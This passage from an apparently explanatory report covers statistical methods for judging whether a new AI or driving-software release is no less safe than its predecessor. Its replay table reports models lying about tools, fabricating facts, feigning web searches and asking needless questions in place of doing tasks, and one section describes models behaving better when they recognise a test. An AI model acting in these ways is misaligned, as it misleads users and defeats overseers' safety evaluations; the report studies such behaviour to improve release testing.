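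The simulation varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. It left out weather, lighting and temporary changes such as roadworks, so it could not have revealed Waymo's trouble with construction zones.

Many of the same researchers have since built a fuller test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe for about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban test track and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Ordinary simulation would also have measured a rate this high, about one crash every 330 miles, so the result doesn't show how well the method measures rare crashes.

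The test was more useful for finding faults that nobody had listed. In one small roundabout, the software froze after steering around a vehicle that had edged into its path, but only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. Liu and colleagues reported the fault and the software's developers fixed it.

The crash rate depends heavily on the simulation. Feng and colleagues' results on the same urban track imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests for earlier Autoware software, although each test was only a short drive. The software, the route and the simulated traffic all differed between the studies, so the gap doesn't show a thousandfold decline in safety. A developer comparing two releases has to run both in the same simulator.

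### Recorded and reconstructed driving

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs new software on records of its past drives to look for regressions, which are situations that the previous release handled correctly and the new one does not. To judge whether the new release is worse overall, Waymo would also have to count the situations that only the previous release fails.

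A recording can't show how other people would have reacted if the car had behaved differently. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulating the other drivers' reactions helps, but *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) warns that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some events simulated as harmless might have ended in a collision. Crashes are especially hard to simulate because they often involve someone behaving unusually.

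Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*. Claims Journal (2021) reports that the study covered 72 crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. 9to5Google reports that Waymo's software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started it. When the software replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes.

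These results are good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes, but they are a poor basis for comparing releases. If two versions both avoid all 52 crashes, their outcomes don't differ in any case. By the 3/n rule, each could still fail in up to about 6% of similar situations. A set of human crashes may also leave out mistakes that only driverless cars make.

### Very rare outputs of language models

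Importance sampling is harder for language models, because nobody can list all the questions that might lead to a harmful answer. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of the problem, estimating how often a small model would choose a particular rare word or word fragment as its next output. They compared two methods, searching for inputs that trigger the output and extrapolating from the model's internal numbers. Searching worked better, and both methods beat plain random sampling.

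The search can fail for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, worked with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found that searches often turned up no trigger and so gave an estimate of zero. They tried splitting the rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if a model's internal state has a one in ten chance of passing each of six stages once it reaches that stage, the chance of passing all six is one in a million, and the tester can estimate each step from a modest sample.

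Splitting was usually more accurate than an older extrapolation method if overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. The older method tended to overestimate, so it was preferable when underestimates were much worse. When comparing versions, overestimating both harm rates by the same factor does not distort the comparison, but overestimating only the predecessor's rate would hide an increase in harm.

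Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a given question. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. Their estimates were about the same as those from ordinary sampling, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would usually produce no harmful answers in that many.

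The developer of the chat assistant could use this method, since it has the necessary access to the model's internals, but it would still need a realistic sample of questions. Angell and colleagues tested fixed sets of questions chosen because they could provoke bad answers, and left ordinary user questions to later work. They also tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

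### Replaying real conversations

Recorded conversations provide realistic questions. Williams and colleagues randomly sample users' messages to an earlier OpenAI model, with identifying details removed, and keep each conversation up to the sampled message. The new model then writes the next answer, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives some of their results per 100,000 answers.

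| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first three forecasts would have been very useful before release. The fourth predicted that fabrications would halve, but they rose by a fifth. The last was 21 times too low and predicted a large fall in a behaviour that then tripled.

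Across all 20 kinds, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Among the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer than that assumption for eight. The comparison on these 11 is more relevant here because a forecast of no change cannot predict a deterioration. But replay's average error, a factor of about 1.75, is too large to support a margin of 1.5.

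Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to count. Pretending to search while using the browser as a calculator first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. That misbehaviour was fairly common, though, and their later review of about 700,000 live conversations could reliably find only new kinds that occurred at least 29 times per million. The assistant's dangerous medical advice occurs once per million, so a plain replay would have to cover tens of millions of conversations to find it reliably.

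Outsiders can do a rougher version with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. This version correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average.

### When simulator errors cancel

A simulator can be wrong about both versions and still get the comparison right. Let c be a version's harm rate in the simulator divided by its rate in live use. Then:

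simulated rate ratio = true rate ratio × (c_new/c_old)

As with an imperfect detector, the error cancels if c is the same for both versions and biases the comparison if it is not.

The OpenAI figures contain an example of each kind. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, harassment rose from 56 to 63 cases per 100,000 answers in live use but fell from 38 to 37 in replay. Replay underestimated GPT-5.4's rate by a factor of 1.7, but most of that error cancels in the ratio of the two models' rates, which was 0.97 in replay and 1.13 in live use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, disallowed sexual content rose from 53 to 89 in live use but fell from 56 to 38 in replay. For the nine kinds of disallowed content in the GPT-5.4 release, the typical error was about 1.5-fold in the rate and 1.4-fold in the ratio, so comparing the two models in replay reduced the error only a little. Some of the remaining error is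 due to chance, because several of these categories had few cases.

Errors are unlikely to cancel when an update changes something the simulator leaves out. Liu and colleagues gave the driving software the exact position of every other vehicle, so it didn't have to work this out from camera images. That might be acceptable for comparing two ways of planning a route. But if a release replaced the vision system, this simulator would show no difference, however badly the new system detected pedestrians. Replay, like shadow mode, also misses any change an update causes in how users behave over a long conversation.

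The simplest way to check a simulator is to run the predecessor in it and compare the result with the predecessor's live record. Williams and colleagues did this by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations it had originally handled. Any difference from its live rate had to come from the replay rather than from a change in users' questions. Most of their largest errors came from the replay, and without that error the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They think the main cause was that the replay generated answers through different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

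For the assistant, replaying a week of conversations with the predecessor should give about 50 dangerous answers, to compare with the 50 from live use. Chance gives that comparison a standard error of about 20%, so the developer would need several weeks of conversations to detect a modest fault in the simulator. The check also gives only c_old, because the developer can't measure c_new until the new version is in use. The developer should therefore record the ratio of the two after every release, as it would for a proxy. If the record is good, the developer could treat a simulated result as a prior estimate and update it with live data.

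The live data used to check a simulator must also be separate from the data used to build it. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 on real roads in Michigan. This close match is not an independent test, because the simulated drivers' errors were adjusted until the crashes resembled real statistics, as the companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explains. A better test would be to tune the simulator on one city and predict the crash rate in another.

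AI agents that use tools are harder to replay, because their actions change what happens next. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the recorded results of the old model's tool calls and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions. This avoids touching live systems, but if the new model makes a different call, there is no recorded result to give it.

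Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the missing results. To test how realistic the simulations were, they showed a model a real run and a simulated one and asked it which was real. At first it picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model may still have overlooked differences that matter for a rare harm.

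### Models that recognise tests

Language models add a source of error that can differ between versions, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose each version gives no dangerous answers in tests it recognises and behaves normally in the rest. If the old version recognises 10% of tests and the new one 40%, the tests will show 90% of the old version's harm rate but only 60% of the new one's. A new version that is 1.5 times as dangerous will then look as safe as its predecessor.

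OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. A model that detects a test may not behave differently, but a developer can't assume that any effect on behaviour is the same for the old and new versions.

Models are less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests because real users wrote them. Williams and colleagues found that rates of test recognition in replay were within a factor of 2.6 of those in live use on three measures. GPT-5.2 recognised their conventional tests largely from obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

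Importance sampling could bring back some of the clues that a case is a test. One parent's question about an infant's dose looks ordinary, but 9,900 questions written from the same template may not. The developer should draw the risky cases from real conversations where it can, and check whether the new version recognises them as tests more often than the old one does.

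## Using the predecessor's record as evidence

By the time a new version is ready, its developer has usually monitored the predecessor for months. The two versions often share training data, filters and engineers, so it seems wasteful to ignore the predecessor's record when judging the new version. Bayesian statistics lets the developer count that record as evidence about the new version. But the two systems differ, and the more weight the developer gives the old record, the less the new version's own harms can change the conclusion.

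### Adding old data to new

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes what an assessor believes about the harm rate before seeing the new data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution, which describes what the assessor should believe afterwards. For rare harms, the gamma distribution is a convenient prior. With parameters a and b, it gives a rate of λ harms per million conversations a probability density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b.

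If the new version then causes k harms in t million conversations, the Poisson probability of that result is proportional to λ^k e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b. So:

posterior mean = (a + k)/(b + t)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier batch of data with a harms in b million conversations.

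Suppose the chat assistant's predecessor gave 300 dangerous answers in 300 million conversations, or six weeks of traffic, and the new version has given 20 in its first 10 million. The new version's observed rate is 2 per million, twice the old one. This is unlikely to be chance, because a version with the old rate would give 20 or more dangerous answers in 10 million conversations only about 0.3% of the time. But if the developer uses the whole old record as the prior, the estimate for the new version is (300 + 20)/(300 + 10), or 1.03 per million, only 3% above the old rate.

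The developer can discount the old data with a power prior, which raises the data's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.1, 300 harms in 300 million conversations count as 30 in 30 million, and the estimate becomes 50 harms in 40 million conversations, or 1.25 per million.

The developer could release the new version whenever there is at least a 95% posterior probability that its harm rate is below 1.5 per million. The last column of the table gives the most harms a new version could have in 10 million conversations and still pass under this rule.

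| Weight on old data | Estimated rate per million | 95% upper bound | Most harms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.03 | 1.13 | 130 |
| One-tenth | 1.25 | 1.55 | 18 |
| None | 2.0 | 2.8 | 9 |

With full weight on the old data, a new version could cause harm at 13 times its predecessor's rate and still pass. Even with one-tenth weight, a version exactly at the margin of 1.5 would pass 82% of the time, compared with at most 5% in an ordinary non-inferiority test. With the same weight, a version twice as dangerous as its predecessor would pass 38% of the time.

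More data eventually corrects the estimate, but slowly. If the new version is twice as dangerous as its predecessor, the estimate with full borrowing does not reach 1.5 until the new version has handled 300 million conversations. By then it will have given about 300 more dangerous answers than its predecessor would have.

### When borrowing is reasonable

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in January, sets out when the US drug regulator might accept this kind of analysis. It describes the same problem in trials that use results from adults to judge a drug for children. Without a discount, the adult data would often meet the standard for success by themselves, whatever the children's results.

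The draft asks companies to justify the old data they use and the weight they give it. They should consider how recent the data are, whether the patients and measurements were similar, and whether medical care has changed since. They should also decide in advance how to select sources, so that they don't pick the most favourable ones, and should include contrary evidence.

In most of the FDA's examples, the earlier data are closer to the new trial than a predecessor's record is to a new AI version. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeated gut infections, used data from an earlier trial of the same product. The trials with children used data from different patients who took the same drug. An AI upgrade changes the product, and the developer has to show that the change did not affect the harm. The old record is more directly relevant to the predecessor's own harm rate,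 but using it that way has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison.

The FDA suggests expressing a prior's influence as an effective sample size, the number of patients who would provide as much information. In the example with one-tenth weight, the prior counts as 30 million conversations and the new data as 10 million, so three-quarters of the evidence about the new version comes from the old one. If a developer reported that share, the weakness of the claim would be much easier to see.

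A developer can also use a mixture prior to make the discount depend on how well the old and new data agree. Suppose it gives a 50% probability that the full old record applies, and 50% to a vague prior worth only one harm in one million conversations. The new data then change those probabilities.

| Harms in 10 million conversations | Probability that the old record applies | Estimated rate per million |
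|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 62% | 1.18 |
| 20 | 14% | 1.79 |

The mixture detects the doubling because 20 harms conflict so clearly with the old record. But it does badly with 15 harms, a 50% increase that is enough to reach the margin. The developer becomes more confident that the old record applies, and the estimate falls to 1.18. Ten million conversations are too few to distinguish a 50% increase from chance, so the method attributes most of the increase to chance. A mixture prior therefore protects against large increases in harm but can still hide the moderate increases that a non-inferiority test is supposed to rule out.

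For trials that borrow old data, the FDA may agree to drop the usual 2.5% limit on false successes and judge the result directly by its posterior probability. The conclusion is then only as reliable as the prior, so the FDA wants companies to simulate what would happen if the prior were wrong, including cases where the drug has no effect. For the assistant, such a simulation would produce the 82% figure above, which should rule out a prior with one-tenth weight.

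### A belief that the new system is no worse

A gamma prior describes the assessor's belief about every possible harm rate, which is far more than most people can defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the worst conclusion that any prior distribution consistent with them would give.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a new system that replaces an old one, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They measure each system's failure probability, which is its chance of failing on a random occasion when it has to act. Both probabilities are unknown, so the assessor's beliefs form a distribution over pairs of values, one for each system. The belief that the new system is "not worse than the existing system"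 is the total probability, c, of all pairs in which the new system's value is no higher than the old one's:

P(p_new ≤ p_old) = c

Engineers and regulators in several industries rely on informal versions of this belief. Littlewood and colleagues ask what it implies about the new system's expected failure probability, both before testing and after tests with no failures. They consider four scenarios, which differ in how much the assessor knows about the old system.

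In the simplest scenario, the assessor knows the old system's failure probability, p_old, exactly and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. If the new system is no worse, its failure probability is at most p_old. If it is worse, the assessor's beliefs don't limit how much worse, so in the worst case it always fails. The worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is therefore c × p_old + (1 − c). If p_old is 0.001 and c is 0.9, this is 0.1009, about 100 times p_old.

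In the next scenario, the assessor is only 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001. The 1% doubt about the old system adds to the 10% doubt about the replacement, because in the worst case the two doubts are never both borne out. There is then a 0.89 probability that both systems have a failure probability of 0.001 and a 0.11 probability that the new one always fails, so the new system's expected failure probability is about 0.111.

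Testing quickly improves this figure, since a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. The worst-case prior then moves the 0.11 to a failure probability, z, low enough to survive the tests fairly often but high enough to matter. After 1,000 clean tests, z is about 0.002. The probability that the new system is that bad has fallen to:

0.11 × 0.998^1000 / (0.11 × 0.998^1000 + 0.89 × 0.999^1000) ≈ 4.3%

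The expected value is then 0.043 × 0.002 + 0.957 × 0.001, or 0.00104. Further clean tests bring it closer to 0.001 but never below, because the worst-case prior contains no lower value for the new system. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 clean tests alone would give a 95% upper bound of 0.0003. The limit of 0.001 comes from how little the assessor said about the old system, and Littlewood and colleagues recommend saying more.

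In the third scenario, the assessor also gives some probability to the old system having no faults. If that probability and c add up to more than 1, both systems might be perfect, and the worst-case value can fall towards zero. The table shows how much difference this makes when the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001.

| Probability that the old system is perfect | c | Before tests | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 |
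|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| Not stated | 1 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.110 | 0.00036 | 0.000037 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.110 | 0.000061 | 0.0000061 |

After 10,000 tests, stating a 0.5 probability of perfection instead of stating none improves the result 27-fold, while raising confidence that the new system is no worse from 90% to 100% hardly changes it. Belief in perfection may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system that has never failed, but it doesn't help with the chat assistant, whose predecessor is known to give dangerous answers.

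### Why the old system's distribution is too optimistic

In the last scenario, the assessor has a complete distribution for the old system's failure probability. Suppose they are also certain that the new system is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it can be too optimistic to use the old distribution as the prior for the new system and update it with the new system's tests, even though this seems cautious when the new system can only be better.

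Suppose the old system's failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the new system has the same two possible values, 1,000 tests without a failure practically rule out the higher one, because a system with that failure probability would pass them all only about 4 times in 100,000. The expected failure probability falls to about 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose the engineers improved the system only if it was bad to begin with, reducing its failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The new system is at least as good as the old one in both cases. But the tests are now much worse at exposing the bad case, because a system that fails once in 1,000 times passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time. After the same clean tests, there is still a 29% chance that the system is the bad one, and the expected failure probability is 0.00036. This estimate is 3.6 times as high as it would be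 without the improvement, because the improvement removed the 1 in 100 failure rate, which testing would have ruled out more easily.

The full calculation uses a beta distribution, which describes beliefs about a probability. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's distribution is Beta(0.9, 900), which has a mean of 0.001. Naively reusing this distribution gives an expected value of 0.9/(900.9 + n) after n clean tests. The table compares this value with the worst case.

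| Clean tests | Naive reuse | Worst case, c = 1 | Worst case, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000473 | 0.000500 | 0.000645 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.000138 | 0.000237 |
| 100,000 | 0.000009 | 0.000026 | 0.000114 |

The error from naive reuse grows with testing. Before any tests, the naive and conservative methods give the same answer if c is 1. After the new system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the conservative figure is 1.7 times the naive one, and after 100,000 it is about three times. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the expected value cannot fall below 0.000086, however many tests the new system passes.

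In the gamma-Poisson example, too, the old record might not be a cautious prior, even if the developer could prove that the new version was no more dangerous than its predecessor. The effect would be smaller in this example because 300 harms are enough to estimate the old rate fairly precisely, which leaves little probability on very high rates.

### Driving mileage with a prior belief

RAND's calculation, which required 275 million miles without a death, uses no information about a car except its mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) repeat the calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* for an assessor who has some confidence in the car's engineering before it goes on the road.

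The assessor believes, with probability θ, that the car meets an engineering goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses it is only just worse than a human driver, since that makes the two hardest to tell apart. To become 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. Each clean mile raises the odds by a tiny factor, which gives:

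n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Here p is the human death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is the goal, a hundredth of that. The car must drive 69 million miles without a death if θ is 0.9, and 476 million if θ is 0.1. At θ = 0.5 the formula gives about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

Deaths make the conservative requirement much stricter. Suppose one person dies and the company wants to claim a death rate about 60% below the human one. A uniform prior, which treats all possible rates as equally likely, requires 1.15 billion miles, but the conservative method with θ = 0.9 requires 3.9 billion. This is partly because Zhao and colleagues allow for the car being as safe as one death in 10^15 miles. In the worst case, every car that meets the goal is that safe, so even one death would be almost impossible unless the car had missed the goal. If the best conceivable rate were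 one death in 10^12 miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles. The assessor would find it hard to justify either choice of best conceivable rate.

Zhao and colleagues also consider an update. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim, and the assessor has confidence c that the new version is no worse.

| c | Further miles needed with the new version, without a death |
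|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 0.99 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 170 million |

At c = 0.8, the new version needs more than twice the mileage that the old one did, even though the assessor now has the old version's record as well. This is because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version met its engineering goal, but has no direct belief about whether the new one does, only an 80% belief that it is no worse than the old one. If the engineering evidence applies equally to the new version, the assessor should say so and not rely on c alone.

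A longer record for the old version does not always help either. If the old version had 10 billion clean miles instead of 69 million, the same formula would require about 260 million miles for the new one. Such a long record suggests that the old version was even better than its goal, and in the worst case the new version is worse than the old one whenever that is true.

### Tests that are not independent

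All these calculations assume that tests are independent, so that passing one doesn't make passing the next more likely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this assumption. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that a failure immediately follows another failure. If this probability is higher than the overall failure probability, failures cluster, with long clean runs between them. At the extreme, every test has the same result as the first, so a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one.

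Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, finds that confidence can eventually fall as failure-free tests accumulate. In its basic example, the assessor is 75% sure that a system's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If the assessor also thinks there is a 10% chance that failures cluster, their worst-case confidence peaks at about 84% after about 26,000 failure-free tests. It then falls to 73% after 100,000 tests and 27% after 300,000.

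This happens because even a good system should have failed a few times by then. If it hasn't, the tests may be flawed, for example because the cases are too easy or the checker misses failures. A few isolated failures can therefore raise confidence, because they show that the tests can detect failures and that failures don't all occur together. If the predecessor gave 50 confirmed dangerous answers in a week and the new version gave none, the developer should test the checker before concluding that the new version is safer.

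AI systems do sometimes cause harm, so their assessors also need methods that allow for failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025) give one in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and states how likely each range is. After any mix of successes and failures, the method gives the lowest probability, consistent with those beliefs, that the system will get through its next m uses without failing. The result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis as the ranges get narrower. But if there are only two ranges, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability to zero. This is because the better range includes a system that never fails, which one failure rules out, and the other includes a system that always fails. An assessor of the assistant would therefore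 need to state beliefs about several ranges to get a useful answer.

Salako and Muhammad stress that whether a prior is conservative depends on the question. The prior that gives the worst expected failure rate is not the one that gives the least confidence that the rate is below a given limit. Zhao and colleagues show that swapping one for the other makes the answer too optimistic. A developer therefore can't use one pessimistic prior for every claim about a release.

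### Where a value for c could come from

One objection is that the answer depends on c, which the assessor supplies. Strigini, who worked on both the replacement and the mileage papers, largely accepts this. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, he writes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could justify beforehand. He and Littlewood argued in 1993 that the flying airliners did before certification added almost no support for claims of one accident per billion hours.

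For the chat assistant, suppose the old rate is one per million and the new version gets through 100,000 conversations without harm. Littlewood and colleagues' formula gives the new version a worst-case expected rate of 1.04 per million if c is 0.99, and 1.39 per million if c is 0.9. Any reassurance from these figures comes almost entirely from c, because a version ten times as dangerous as its predecessor would still get through 100,000 conversations without harm 37% of the time.

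Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a number on this belief, but they suggested several kinds of evidence that could support a value for c. If programmers have only fixed a fault, they are more likely to have improved the system than made it worse, so 0.5 would be a cautious value. If the new system is the old one with an added safety check, c could be close to 1 but not equal to it, because the check might introduce a fault of its own. Mathematical analysis of both programs could also support a high value, to the extent that the analysis tools have a good record.

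The case of an added check carries over best to AI. If the only change is a filter that withholds some answers about drug doses, it is hard to see how the new version could give more dangerous doses than before, although the filter might also withhold an urgent warning. The argument about fixing faults is much weaker for a retrained model, because training that corrects one behaviour can change many others.

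A developer could also use its past releases to estimate the probability that a new update is no worse than its predecessor. If 18 of 20 earlier updates were no worse, a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.86. A perfect record of 20 would give 0.95, and reaching 0.99 would take a perfect record of 98. Few developers could know their record, since checking whether each release was worse requires the large comparisons they hoped to avoid. Zhao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from a general trend of improvement, because a system can improve on average while some updates, possibly including the latest, make it worse.

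Paired tests provide better evidence, but they also reveal a problem with the definition of c. In the earlier replay example, the new version alone failed in 15 conversations and the old version alone in 10. With a uniform prior, the probability that the new version is no worse is only 16%. But if replay represents live use perfectly, the same data give a probability above 99% that the new version is less than 1.5 times as dangerous. When two versions are almost equally safe, c will often be near 0.5, even if both are acceptable. The developer should therefore define c as the probability that the new version's harm rate is less than 1.5 times the old one's.

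That probability has to allow for errors in the replay. OpenAI's replayed rate ratios for disallowed content were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4. Errors of that size here would lower the probability from 99% to about 80%.

A value of 0.8 would help but would not settle the question. Suppose the assessor gives probability c to the new version being exactly as safe as its predecessor, and probability 1 − c to its being exactly 1.5 times as dangerous. The sequential score for non-inferiority then only has to raise the odds from c/(1 − c) to 19. The table shows how long that would take on average for an equally safe version with half the assistant's traffic.

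| c | Score needed | Harms, both versions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 144 | 3 weeks |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 76 | 11 days |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 37 | 5 days |
| 0.95 or more | 1 or less | None | None |

A developer who can argue for a c of 0.95 needs no live evidence, which is a good reason not to let the developer choose the value. If it used 0.9 when the evidence justified only 0.5, its claimed 95% confidence would be about 68%. The FDA's advice on priors would help here too. The assessor should list the evidence for and against a value and fix it before anyone sees the live results. It should also publish the conclusion for several values, so that readers who think 0.9 is too generous can see what 0.5 would have required.

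## Controlling error over many releases

A developer that releases a new version every month has to decide twelve times a year whether the new version is "no worse" than the last. Even if the developer follows its own rules correctly each time, the assistant can become much more dangerous over a few years. The chance of making at least one wrong decision also grows with each release it tests.

### How small increases and small risks add up

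A margin allows some increase in harm at each release, and these increases compound. If each of ten releases raises the harm rate by 10%, the final rate is 1.1^10, or 2.59, times the original. If each raises it by 25%, the final rate is 9.3 times the original, which would take the chat assistant from 50 dangerous answers a week to about 466.

This drift can happen even when every test result is correct. Suppose the margin is 1.5, each test takes three weeks, and every candidate gives dangerous answers 20% more often than the version in use. Each candidate is acceptable under the developer's rule and has about a 40% chance of passing. After about 25 attempts, or a year and a half, ten will have passed, and the assistant will give about 310 dangerous answers a week.

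The harm rate will drift upward over many releases only if something consistently makes candidates more dangerous than their predecessors. This could easily happen, for example if the developer trains each version to refuse fewer questions because users dislike refusals. If candidates were instead safer as often as they were more dangerous, more of the safer ones would pass and the harm rate would tend to fall.

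The risk of approving an unacceptable version also accumulates over releases. If each of 20 unacceptable versions has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* reports that this chance exceeds one half after 14 updates, or after 139 updates if the chance of error per test is 0.5%.

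These are worst cases, because most candidates are probably acceptable. If one in five is unacceptable, the chance of a wrong release in 20 attempts is about 18%. The 5% chance of passing also applies only to versions exactly at the margin. In a three-week test with a margin of 1.5, a version twice as dangerous as its predecessor would pass less than 0.1% of the time. For a developer with this much data, drift is probably the bigger risk.

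Failed attempts count too, because each resubmission is another chance of a false pass.

### Six policies for updating medical software

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of medical AI agree on a procedure for changes in advance and then update their software without a separate review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated six such policies for software that detects a disease. They judged the software by its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), and counted an update as acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

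| Policy | Final sensitivity, candidates slowly worsen | Final sensitivity, candidates improve, then alternate | Average sensitivity, each candidate 4 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
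| Test against all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| The same, with extra budget for proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one candidate to the next. Testing only against the latest version let through about nine of these updates, and the software lost about 7 points on each measure. Testing against all approved versions let through only about one update.

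Testing only against the first version prevented that decline but failed in the second simulation, where the candidates improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Almost any of them could beat the weak original, so the policy approved about 42 updates and lost much of the earlier improvement.

The error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of about 15 time steps. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. Without a window, the budget would eventually run out and almost nothing could pass.

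This protection delays useful updates. When every candidate was 4 points better than the version in use, the basic budget policy achieved about two-thirds of the average gain from approving everything. In another simulation, the software improved by training on more patients. The budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 95%, almost the same as approving everything, but its average sensitivity over the simulation was 82.5%, compared with 92.2% for approving everything. Whether the protection is worth the delay therefore depends on how often the developer proposes bad updates.

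The results also depend on the patients staying much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, the budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. They concluded that automatic policies can't control error indefinitely without sacrificing many useful updates, and suggested a full expert review every couple of years.

For a single harm rate, a candidate that is acceptable compared with the safest earlier version is acceptable compared with all of them. This makes it unnecessary to compare each candidate with every earlier version, which would be slow for the chat assistant because each comparison needs weeks of traffic.

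### Choosing a candidate before testing it

Developers usually try many candidates before they release one, and this search can produce false passes even within a single release. Zhang and colleagues propose separating the search from the test. The developer builds, compares and chooses candidates on one set of data, then freezes the chosen candidate and runs it and the predecessor on a second set of cases that were not used to choose it. If the candidate fails the non-inferiority test for any group of users, the developer keeps the predecessor. A new attempt requires new data or a sequential plan fixed in advance.

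A simulation of 20,000 trials compared the release rules, using 32 groups and 512 cases per group. The new version's score was lower than its predecessor's by 0.022 in one group, slightly more than the tolerated 0.02, and higher in the others. The no-detected-harm rule led to release in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority rule.

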